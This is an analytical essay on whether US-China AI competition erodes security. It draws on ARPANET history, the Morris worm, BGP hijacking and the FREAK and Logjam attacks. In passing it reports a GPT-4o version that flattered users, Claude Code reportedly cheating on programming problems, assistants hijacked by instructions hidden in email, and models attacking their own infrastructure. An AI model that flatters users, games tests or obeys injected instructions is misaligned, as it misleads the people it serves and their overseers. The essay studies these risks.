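# Competition between nations in artificial intelligence and the neglect of security

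## What does it mean to say that a race makes AI less secure?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the result as a matter of national power. A common worry is that this rivalry makes AI less secure, because security work takes time and developers in a hurry leave some of it undone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts scored the dangers of AI, lists competition as a separate risk, and one expert traced "quite severe" harms to corner-cutting and pressure to deploy.

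The claim that a race makes AI less secure is too vague to check. An AI company can be insecure in several largely unrelated ways, and it can be careless even when it isn't in a hurry.

### Security and safety

Security is the protection of computer systems, models and secrets against people or programs that try to steal, alter, disrupt or misuse them. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use a message sent over a noisy line to show why the presence of an opponent matters. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number that the recipient recalculates from the text to check for changes. This doesn't stop an eavesdropper, who can rewrite the message and attach a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender and recipient need a secret key.

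Safety is the wider aim that an AI system does no serious harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. When an attacker takes control of a self-driving car and crashes it, the break-in is a failure of security and the crash is a failure of safety. A medical AI that protects its patient records from thieves can still be unsafe, because a bias learned from its training data can harm people without any attack.

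Writers define "safety" differently. Lin and colleagues would reserve the word for unintended harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, also counts harm from malicious misuse, the wider sense given above. The choice of word matters less than keeping evidence about safety separate from evidence about security. Much of the writing on AI races concerns safety, and showing that competition makes developers careless about bias does not by itself prove that it makes them careless about keeping out intruders.

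### What there is to steal

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone who copies this file has the model.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one costs almost nothing, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief gets the finished model without the failed experiments, data gathering and months of computing. The developer still has the model, but its years of spending no longer give it any advantage over the thief.

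A thief who steals a frontier model still needs a great many specialised chips to run it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that he expects computing power to be the main constraint on states that steal a model. The thief also doesn't get the staff who will build the next model. But no one can recall a copy once it has been stolen, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

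A rival can also obtain a model's abilities without stealing its weights. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Or a rival can use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation transfers some of the abilities without access to the weights, so protecting the weights better does not prevent it.

### Who is racing whom

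Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models. China has dozens of developers. Its specialists include DeepSeek, which began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, and Moonshot AI. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are technology giants with their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of the month. Gul adds that the Chinese companies compete with one another as hard as they do with foreign ones.

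The race described so far is a commercial one, for customers, investment and staff. The national race is between two governments, which do not seem to want quite the same thing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate China's frontier models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists among CAISI's tasks both finding security vulnerabilities in foreign systems and assessing "the state of international AI competition".

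Beijing's aims look more practical. Chan (2026), a China specialist who testified to Congress in April, said that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of valuable task. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a country more interested in efficient models and wide adoption. Spending plans fit that description. Brookings reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

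The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes a darker view, describing the free release of Chinese weights as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee is arguing for countermeasures, so its reading of Beijing's motives calls for some caution. But its report illustrates how the commercial and national races overlap. A Chinese company may give a model away to win users from a domestic rival, and Washington will still treat the release as a move by China.

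In the strict sense, a race is a contest in which much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, so each side gains by speed. Selling cheap, useful AI to the world's businesses is not obviously a race in this sense, since second place is also quite profitable. Reaching AGI might be one. Writers on the subject seldom use the term so strictly. Kreps and colleagues did not ask the contributors to their edited volume for a common definition and did not get one, and they point to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China. But a government that thinks it is in a race will hurry whether or not there is a prize for winning, so the belief is enough to explain haste. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing ahead while voicing their own concerns about the dangers.

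The commercial race should be distinguished from the national one because the two call for different remedies. Even if every Chinese developer closed, OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not end that competition. An American law that bound all American developers equally would ease the pressure between them, but it would leave the worry about China unchanged or make it worse.

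People who favour speed usually have a lead in mind, meaning the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. Estimates of the American lead vary a good deal:

- CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier.
- Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and by anything from four months to 14.
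- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap may reach nine months.
- Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Business Today (2026) reports it, declares the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March.

The Stanford figure conflicts with the others less than it seems to. A lead in months measures how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today, whereas 2.7% is a difference in scores, and a small difference can take many months to close if scores rise slowly. The choice of measure still matters, because a government that believes it is eight months ahead can accept some delay for security, but will probably think it cannot if it believes its lead is only 2.7%.

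The lead also roughly limits how much stolen weights are worth to a rival. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. On that measure, someone who steals a frontier model saves a lot of money compared with building it, but gains only about four months over someone who waits for a free one. The weights are therefore worth less to a rival than their development cost suggests, though four months may matter a great deal if the model is good at breaking into computers.

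### Four claims in one

The statement that racing makes AI less secure bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Developers guard their models poorly, so that outsiders or disloyal staff can steal them.
2. Companies release AI products with holes that attackers can use.
3. Developers contain their own models poorly during testing, so that a model can reach systems it should not.
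4. Governments adopt AI systems, or clear them for use, before checking them.

Evidence on theft is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but this offers limited reassurance because a competent intelligence service does not announce its successes. A better guide is how strong an attacker a company could keep out, which RAND, an American research organisation, grades on a five-level scale. Once a developer such as DeepSeek has published its weights, nobody needs to steal them, though its users may inherit many vulnerabilities.

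A company can protect its model weights very well and still sell an assistant that a stranger can hijack by hiding instructions in an email. Customers bear much of the harm from flawed products like this. The habit of rushing out flawed products is older than AI, and Facebook's motto was once "move fast and break things".

Containment is the newest of these problems, since the threat is the model itself. Developers commonly test a model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits its access to the internet and to files. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists among its priorities the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on.

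The same authors write that the gap between the adoption of AI, including for government and national security work, and readiness to secure it "continues to widen". Their priorities are based on interviews and a workshop with leaders and specialists, so this is informed opinion, not a measurement. Some of them work for firms that sell AI security, a conflict of interest that they disclose at length. Even a precise measurement of the gap would not show what caused it, because adoption can outpace security simply by growing very fast.

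### When haste is to blame

That last difficulty affects all four claims. It is fairly easy to show that security is weak, but much harder to show that a race weakened it. Competition also does not always weaken security. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all counteract competitive pressure, and concludes that the effects of this pressure need to be established in each setting.

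A reasonable test is whether someone skipped or postponed a known precaution because of time pressure or rivalry. Suppose a company normally hires outside experts to attack a product before launch. A competitor announces something similar, so the company moves its launch forward by two weeks and postpones the outside test until afterwards. Criminals then get in through a flaw that the test would have found. This breach would be due to haste. If the experts had done the test and missed the flaw, it would be due to ordinary error. If a manager had cancelled the test to save the fee, with no deadline approaching, it would be due to thrift, and a company with no competitors might have done the same. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly list race dynamics, accidents and corporate indifference as separate factors that worsen AI risks.

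A case from telecommunications shows why the reason for skipping a precaution matters. In 2012 a US House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE endangered American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The House Homeland Security Committee, which tells the story as a warning about Chinese AI, says the carriers bought the equipment because it was affordable and worked. Price therefore explains why they skipped a known precaution, even if no one was in a rush.

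Brundage's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues tries to apply a test of this kind to AI companies. By 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. The change could reflect haste or better testing. If better testing were the whole explanation, Brundage reasons, companies would fix a larger share of known or easily discovered faults before release. But OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems.

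This is the right sort of argument, but the evidence is thin. We cannot tell from two embarrassing releases what share of faults the companies caught. Also, flattery and cheating are safety failures that involve no attacker, so they are relevant to security only by analogy. Brundage also cites more direct evidence of motive. Under their policies at the time, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each relax their safeguards if others did. The policies therefore accepted rivalry as a reason to relax safeguards, but they do not prove that any company did so.

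The hardest cases to judge are precautions that no company could have finished in time. Bengio and colleagues expect some protections for model weights, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years, and they note that private companies lack governments' classified intelligence about attackers. On one view, a developer without such protections has skipped nothing, because they were not yet available. On another, which Brundage in effect holds, companies that expect to build extremely capable systems within months or a few years, and know that their defences will take longer, have chosen to go ahead anyway. The second view seems stronger where the developer could have waited and said that competition was why it didn't. Without evidence of this kind, weak protection against the most capable states shows only that such protection is difficult to build.

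The test will miss some cases because companies rarely write down that they dropped a safeguard to beat a rival, and a firm that never had time to hire a security team may not know which precautions it is missing. Hindsight also causes false positives, since after a break-in almost any missing measure looks like one that everybody knew about. The most useful evidence therefore dates from before the failure, such as a published standard, an internal warning, or a changed launch date.

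## Why was the early internet built without security?

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) switched on in 1969 so that the universities it funded could share expensive computers. In 1983 the ARPANET adopted TCP/IP, a set of protocols, or rules for exchanging data, that computers on the internet still follow. TCP/IP didn't encrypt data or let a computer confirm who was contacting it. Several of the people involved have since explained why, and some of the arguments they had at the time are on record, so the early internet is an unusually good case for finding out whether haste was to blame.

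### What the designers wanted

The standard statement of their aims is David Clark's *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the chief architect of the protocols for most of the 1980s. The overriding goal was to connect networks that already existed. Beneath it Clark listed seven more, in order of importance:

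1. Communication continues when networks fail, or when gateways do (gateways, now usually known as routers, pass data from one network to the next).
2. The internet supports several types of communications service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a new computer takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources that people use.

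Clark's paper does not mention security. When he reissued it with a commentary in 2013, he found the omission "somewhat odd" and could not quite reconstruct what he and his colleagues had been thinking. Around 2008, he had put security first in his requirements for a possible new internet.

Clark put the goal of surviving failures first because a military network might have to work in a hostile environment. But as he pointed out in 2013, nothing in his discussion of failures suggests that somebody might cause them on purpose. Surviving failures also doesn't protect against forged messages, since a network that can route around a bombed gateway will deliver those reliably too.

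Accountability ranked last because an army at war cares more about getting equipment running than about recording who used it. Accounting mostly meant records of use, like those a telephone company keeps for billing, though *Making the Unaccountable Internet* (2022) traces how the word's meaning shifted in the ARPANET's early years. Such records would also have helped to trace an intruder, so the low ranking weakened security even if nobody had intruders in mind.

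### How a packet travels

To send a file, a computer cuts it into small packets and puts a header, typically 40 bytes long, on the front of each. The header gives the addresses of the sender and the destination. A gateway reads the destination address, looks up which of its neighbours is the best next step, passes the packet on and keeps no record of it. The next gateway does the same, until the packet arrives.

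Gateways don't need to check the sender's address to deliver a packet, so the sender can put anything there, as with the return address on an envelope. The header also carries a checksum, but a forger can compute a valid one.

When an attacker forges a return address, replies go to the address's real owner. In TCP, the part of TCP/IP that manages connections, each side numbers the data it sends from a starting number that the other must acknowledge, so the attacker needs a number that only the real owner receives. In 1985, however, Robert Tappan Morris, a student working at Bell Labs, showed that an attacker could predict this number in a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and could then pose as a machine that the victim trusted.

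The designers built gateways to keep no record of the packets they forwarded, because of the goal that Clark ranked first. If a gateway had kept essential information about a conversation and then failed, the conversation would have been lost. The designers therefore stored that information only in the computers at the two ends, an approach that Clark named "fate-sharing", and he recognised that it placed more trust in those computers. The designers also required each member network only to carry a packet of reasonable size with reasonable reliability. Requiring every network to verify senders would have excluded those that could not.

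The early internet left security to the computers connected to it. Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, told eWeek in *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014) that each computer was supposed to defend itself and to refuse anyone it could not validate. This division of labour is defensible, but the design gave the computers no common way to do either.

### Did nobody think of security?

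The usual explanation, which has much truth in it, is that nobody worried about security because all the users knew one another. The ARPANET had only 37 nodes in 1973, and outsiders could not join. David Walden, who helped build its first routers at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), says in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that anyone who misbehaved would have lost their job. *SoK* (2016), a survey of protocol design, likewise finds that the protocols of this period assume everyone shares the same goal.

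But some people had thought about security early on. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, proposed a packet network for the military and devoted a whole volume of *On Distributed Communications* (1964) to secrecy. He assumed that spies would already be inside the system and aimed to make stealing information too expensive to be worthwhile. Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022) explains that Baran wanted to encrypt everything, sensitive or not, so that encryption would not itself show which messages were valuable. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) listed wiretapping and the theft of files among the dangers of sharing computers remotely, and asked whether foreign intelligence services might take an interest.

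At a University of Colorado seminar in January 1972, computer scientists debated what credentials should accompany data across a network. Peter Denning proposed something like caller ID, because a computer's operator could see packets arriving but not who had sent them. Most participants opposed the idea, and the view that people have a right to be anonymous prevailed. Denning later told Xconomy that his proposal would have thwarted many later attacks.

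That seems to overrate the proposal somewhat, because an identity is only useful if it is hard to forge, and in 1972 nobody had published a practical way for strangers on a network to prove who they were. An attacker who takes over a legitimate computer also inherits its identity. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that security never occurred to anyone, since the participants considered a precaution and rejected it on principle. There is no sign that they were short of time.

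The historian Bradley Fidler calls the usual story incomplete. He told Xconomy that the Defense Department ran a parallel project for the military and intelligence agencies, for whom an unprotected network was useless. Design of its encryption system began in 1973, and the system was working by 1976. The project also produced the private line interface, a device that sat between a sensitive computer and the ARPANET and encrypted messages before they entered the shared network. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) dates it to about 1973 at BBN, the firm that built the ARPANET's routers. Military users could send secrets over civilian lines without the civilians having to change anything. In 1983 the military, worried by the ARPANET's growth, moved its own computers to a separate network.

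*Cybersecurity governance* (Fidler, 2017) concludes that the lack of security technology on the early internet was "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise". It attributes the lack mainly to the policy of the Defense Department, which had separated research on networks from research on protecting them and kept the security technology for military use.

### The encryption that Cerf could not share

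Vint Cerf worked on both the public internet and a secret, secure version of it. In *Vint Cerf*, a 2009 interview with Scientific American, he recalled that the only encryption technology he could get in 1973 was classified. He said he was helping the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, build the secure version, but couldn't tell his friends about it.

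In Freshfields' *Turing with Vint and Whit*, a 2023 joint interview with Cerf, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that Larry Roberts, who ran the ARPANET programme, asked the NSA for help with security in 1972. According to Diffie, the two sides could not agree because Roberts's office did not want to fund classified research and the NSA official he met did not want to do unclassified research.

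Distributing keys was another obstacle. With the encryption of the time, sender and recipient needed the same secret key, and someone had to deliver it to them physically, which Cerf calls "a nightmare". In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution, public-key encryption, in which each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it, so no one has to deliver a secret key. Cerf told Scientific American in *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke* that this came just too late. In 1976 it was still a speculative mathematical paper, and he and his colleagues settled their protocols in 1978, before they had a practical, unclassified version to use.

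This explains the design in 1973 well, but the switch to TCP/IP in 1983 less well. By then the US government had published an encryption standard for companies to use, and Cerf himself had used it in an experimental device for encrypting packets. RSA, the first practical public-key system, had been public for about five years. Cerf gives another reason for leaving encryption out in South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*. He had been working on the internet for years and wanted to see it run. He had to get the protocols onto several operating systems and had set a deadline for the changeover, and stopping to add public-key encryption "would not have aided my sense of urgency". Steve Lukasik, a former head of ARPA, gave a similar reason in 2000, when Times Higher Education reported him as saying that the question of security had been deliberately avoided to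 get the job done.

So haste was part of the cause, since someone skipped a known precaution to save time. But Cerf does not mention a rival, only an engineer's ordinary impatience with a long project. Inconvenience was another reason. Graduate students did most of the work on the early internet, and Cerf doubted that they would look after their keys during exams. He thought that users might have avoided such an awkward network, and that encryption could come later.

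Cerf's account may not be fully reliable, because he was recalling decisions from decades earlier and stressed different causes in different interviews. In the 2009 interview he also seems to say he was working with the NSA in 1973, while in the later ones he says 1975.

Neither Cerf nor Diffie thinks leaving encryption out was a mistake. Diffie calls it "incredibly lucky", since a network that could keep people out would have kept new companies out too. Cerf argues that security "is retrofittable into the internet", and for web pages he has largely been right. HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, encrypts web traffic without any change to the packets underneath.

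### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, by then a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program from a computer at MIT. It was a worm, meaning a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. It infected two common types of computer running Berkeley Unix, and it had several ways in:

- Sendmail, the usual mail program, had a debugging feature that let a stranger send it commands. Many sites were running it with the feature switched on.
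- Finger, a program for looking up users, did not check the length of the requests it received. The worm sent one that was too long, and the excess spilled into a part of memory where the computer ran it as instructions.
- Many users had passwords that the worm could guess, such as their own names or common words.
- Unix let administrators list other machines whose users could log in without a password. Once the worm had one machine, it could often walk into the next.

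Before settling on a machine, the worm checked whether another copy was already there. Morris expected administrators to fake the answer, so he programmed the worm to stay one time in seven even if the answer was yes. That rate was far too high. The worm did not delete anything, but copies accumulated until the computers were too busy to do anything else.

Accounts of the worm usually say that it hit 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet, but the true number is unknown. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that the figure came from someone's guess that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten per cent of them.

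Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and had fixes ready within about a day. But many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, so they could not receive the emails that explained what to do. Within weeks DARPA funded a permanent emergency centre, the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

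The internet's protocols had little to do with the worm, though people often cite it as a consequence of building the internet without security. Its packets came from real computers with genuine addresses, so Denning's caller ID would have let them through. Encryption would have hidden the packets' contents in transit but not stopped them. The worm exploited an ordinary programming error in Finger, password-free logins that existed because users trusted each other, and a convenient debugging feature that people had not bothered to turn off. Nothing suggests that deadlines or competition caused any of these weaknesses.

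### Routing on trust

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find paths across them. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on. When a router receives several announcements that cover the same address, it generally uses the one for the most specific block. If the announcements are for the same block, it generally uses the one with the shortest path, other things being equal.

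Nothing in an announcement proves that it is true, so a network that claims someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, will receive some or all of their traffic. Boston University compares a false announcement to telling the post office that you own your neighbour's house and want its mail.

Thieves made use of this on 24 April 2018. They announced about 1,300 of Amazon's addresses through a small internet provider in Ohio, including some used by Amazon's directory service, which translates website names into numerical addresses. For about two hours, part of the internet sent its directory queries to the thieves' server, which gave a false address for MyEtherWallet, a site where people managed cryptocurrency. Visitors arrived at a copy of the site hosted in Russia. Their browsers displayed a warning because the thieves did not have the certificate that HTTPS requires. Some visitors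 clicked past it and logged in, and together they lost about $150,000.

Kirk Lougheed of Cisco and Yakov Rekhter of IBM sketched BGP on napkins over lunch in January 1989, when the internet was outgrowing its existing routing protocol. Two months earlier, the Morris worm had shown that not everyone on the network was friendly. Clark had also written in 1988 that gateways under different managements exchanged routing information even though they did "not completely trust each other". Lougheed and Rekhter seem to have trusted the operators of networks, a much smaller group than the users, while they dealt with an urgent problem. Trust and haste therefore both played a part, but the haste came from the internet's growth and not from a rival.

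The repair has been slow. It uses the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose main specification dates from 2012. The owner of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks run software called a validator, which downloads and checks these statements, and their routers reject announcements that conflict with them. By May 2024, owners had signed statements for just over half of the routes on the older and larger part of the internet's address system.

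One reason for the delay is that a signature is useful only if other networks check it, and checking mostly protects other networks' addresses. Each network therefore has some reason to let the others go first. A network also cannot switch to a better routing protocol on its own, because the protocol is only useful if its neighbours use it too.

Even if every network adopted RPKI, an attacker could still announce a false path that ends at the rightful owner, because the check covers only the network at the end of the path. Until then, a network that checks routes can still lose traffic by passing it to a neighbour that doesn't. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) examines the hijacks that remain possible, and *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) measures how networks forward traffic for addresses that fail the check. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) examines vulnerabilities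 in RPKI itself, both in its specifications, which run to 50 documents, and in its software. It cites a measurement in which 72% of validators were the same program, Routinator, so a serious bug in that program could affect most of the networks that check.

Cerf's confidence that security can be added later is therefore more justified for some parts of the internet than for others. Two parties can start using HTTPS whenever they like, but safer routing requires cooperation among thousands of networks that have never dealt with one another.

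### Weak encryption by law

Rivalry between states did weaken the internet's security, but not by making anyone hurry. The clearest case is the American restriction on exporting encryption.

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the domain of the NSA (National Research Council, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). Academic work like Diffie and Hellman's threatened this position, and Hellman later described the agency's reaction as "apoplectic" (Technology's Stories, *Regulating Contested Reality*). The NSA had reason to worry, because part of its job was to read foreign communications, and good encryption in foreign hands would make that harder. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. The resulting quarrel lasted through the 1990s, and *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson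 and Bankston, 2015) calls it the "Crypto Wars".

In practice, a company could easily export ordinary software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in under 13 days. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a 40-bit message in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations. The 128-bit keys that American customers could buy have 2^88 times as many values, which makes such a search infeasible. For RSA keys, which an attacker breaks by factoring a large number, the export limit was 512 bits.

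At this time Netscape, which made the leading web browser, was writing the forerunner of today's web encryption. To comply with the law, it included weak "export" modes alongside the strong ones. A browser and a website began each connection by agreeing on a mode that both supported. The US government relaxed the rules in 2000, but much software kept the export modes, because removing them might cut off people with old browsers and keeping them seemed harmless.

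In March 2015 a team including researchers from the French institute INRIA and Microsoft announced an attack called FREAK, which worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the line between them changes the request, so that it asks for the export mode.
3. The website, if it still supports that mode, sends back a 512-bit RSA key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
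5. The attacker factors the key, which in 2015 took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and can then read and alter the traffic.

Breaking a weak key took seven hours, too long to do while a visitor waited for a page to load, but many websites used the same key for long periods, so an attacker could break it in advance. More than a third of the HTTPS servers that browsers trusted still accepted the export mode.

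That May, an overlapping team announced Logjam, an attack that worked without a bug in the browser. It exploited another way of agreeing on a key, which Diffie and Hellman had introduced in their 1976 paper. The two sides share a large prime number p and a number g, both public. One side picks a secret number a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p, and the other does the same with a secret number b. Each can then work out the remainder of g^(ab), which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper has to recover a or b, which is very hard if p is large enough.

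The export rules had limited p to 512 bits. As with FREAK, the attacker changed the browser's request to one for the weak mode. The website's signature on its reply did not cover the choice of mode, so the browser could not detect the change. Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on p, and around four-fifths of the vulnerable websites used the same prime. The researchers spent about a week on calculations for that prime, and could then break individual connections in roughly a minute.

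The weak encryption was originally a result of government policy, not haste or cost, since companies were already selling strong encryption at home. It was still dangerous 15 years after the rules changed because of ordinary neglect and a programming error. The government had meant the weakness for foreigners, but the same software served everyone. Researchers demonstrated FREAK on several websites, including the NSA's own, nsa.gov.

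## Why can it pay to ship software before it is secure?

Unlike the designers of the internet's protocols, the companies that sold software for personal computers in the 1980s and 1990s had competitors to beat, and their products were often easy to break into. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, blamed incentives rather than careless engineers. The paper helped to found security economics, the study of how people's incentives affect the security of their systems.

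### The race to become the standard

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Many products have a network effect, meaning that they are worth more to each user as more people use them. When software developers came to expect that the PC would outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote their programs for the PC first, which gave customers another reason to buy a PC.
2. Software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. If several companies sell much the same program, they can keep undercutting one another until the price no longer covers the cost of development.
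3. Customers find it expensive to switch, because they have to convert their files and retrain their staff.
4. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company.
5. Entering early is therefore extremely important, and a company that holds back its product to make it secure may lose the market.

A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain from entering a market before others. Where this advantage is large, Anderson considered it "perfectly rational" to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", an attitude he attributed to Microsoft.

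Switching costs help a software company keep profiting from the customers it wins by shipping early. *Economics* (Anderson, 2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a hypothetical firm that has paid $150 a head for Microsoft Office for its 100 staff, or $15,000 in all. The firm will move to a free alternative if switching would cost less than $15,000, but if it would cost more, Microsoft can raise its price. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian concluded that a software company's value equals its customers' total switching costs, so customers who arrive during a bad first version are still valuable years later.

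Suppose that winning a market is worth $10 billion to a company, and that six months of security work would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The delay costs the company $1 billion on average, so the work pays only if it saves the company more than that. Customers' losses don't count toward that saving unless the customers can make the company pay for them or take their business elsewhere.

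A later product can still win, though. Facebook came after MySpace and Friendster and beat both. Anderson admitted that the economics of networks had its "complexities and controversies", and his argument is weaker in a market where a better product can overtake an established one.

Besides shipping quickly, a platform such as Windows needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT had access controls, which limit what each user and program may do, but most applications ran with an administrator's powers, so the controls often made no difference. According to Anderson, a company fighting for dominance will let every program run without restrictions until its own position is safe. It may then add security, preferably of a kind that also makes it harder for customers to leave. He saw the same sequence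 in IBM's mainframes and in Symbian, an early operating system for mobile phones.

Microsoft's history fits Anderson's explanation, since its reform came in 2002, when it had no real competitor on the PC. That does not prove motive. Microsoft certainly knew about the precaution, since Windows NT included it, but Anderson inferred the reason for neglecting it from the market and did not cite any internal decision. Products also tend to improve with age for more ordinary reasons, such as customer complaints.

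The race between Microsoft and Netscape to dominate web browsing had a similar effect. Both adopted a form of encryption that leaves users to decide whether to trust a website's certificate. Visitors to the fake MyEtherWallet site made this decision badly in 2018 when they clicked past a warning. A competing system, SET, would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which would have cost too much.

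How well this reasoning fits AI companies is debatable. A frontier model's costs resemble those of an operating system, except that every answer requires expensive computing. Having more users also doesn't make a chatbot much more useful to each of them. The closest parallel is probably with developers, since an AI company that wants other firms to build products on its models has the same reason Microsoft had to keep restrictions light.

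Shipping early can also be good for customers. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people need it or a million, so it makes sense to sell first and fix the program once it has more users. In the model, a monopolist releases its program too late, and so with fewer bugs than would be best for society. When there are two competitors, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and spends more on patches. Customers get to use the product sooner, but when the bugs are security flaws, whether that is worth it depends on who the flaws harm.

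### Who pays when security fails

Anderson's favourite evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, a court believed a Citibank customer, Dorothy Judd, over the bank's experts when she denied making certain withdrawals. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks insisted that their systems did not make mistakes, and told customers who complained that they were lying or confused, or had been robbed by a friend or relative.

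Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes a policeman who returned from holiday to find his account empty, with six withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not recall making. When he complained, the bank had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception. The trial revealed that the bank had nobody managing security and changed its software as often as twice a week.

British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud, even though it was the American banks that had to pay for fraud. The British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson concluded that the British wanted the hardware mainly so that they could point to it in a dispute. American banks did not need it for that, and in risky areas such as New York they installed cameras, which did settle disputes. False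 claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers said that paying up would bring a flood of them.

Varian suggested to Anderson that this was a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else pays for their mistakes. That seems right, but Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks, and a comparison between a few countries cannot rule out other differences between them. Banks that did not bear the losses also became careless even though no one was in a hurry.

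Software companies were in much the same position as the British banks, since a flaw in a program mostly hurt the people who had bought it. One way vendors kept the losses on customers was to offer to send a technician to install an upgrade for a substantial fee. Many customers installed it themselves to save money, and so lost much of their ability to sue if the upgrade corrupted their files.

Some of the harm falls on people who are not customers. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. For example, attackers often take over thousands of poorly protected computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Varian observed that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computer, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon. If buyers don't want to pay to protect others, a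 software company has little reason to supply that protection.

### What buyers cannot see

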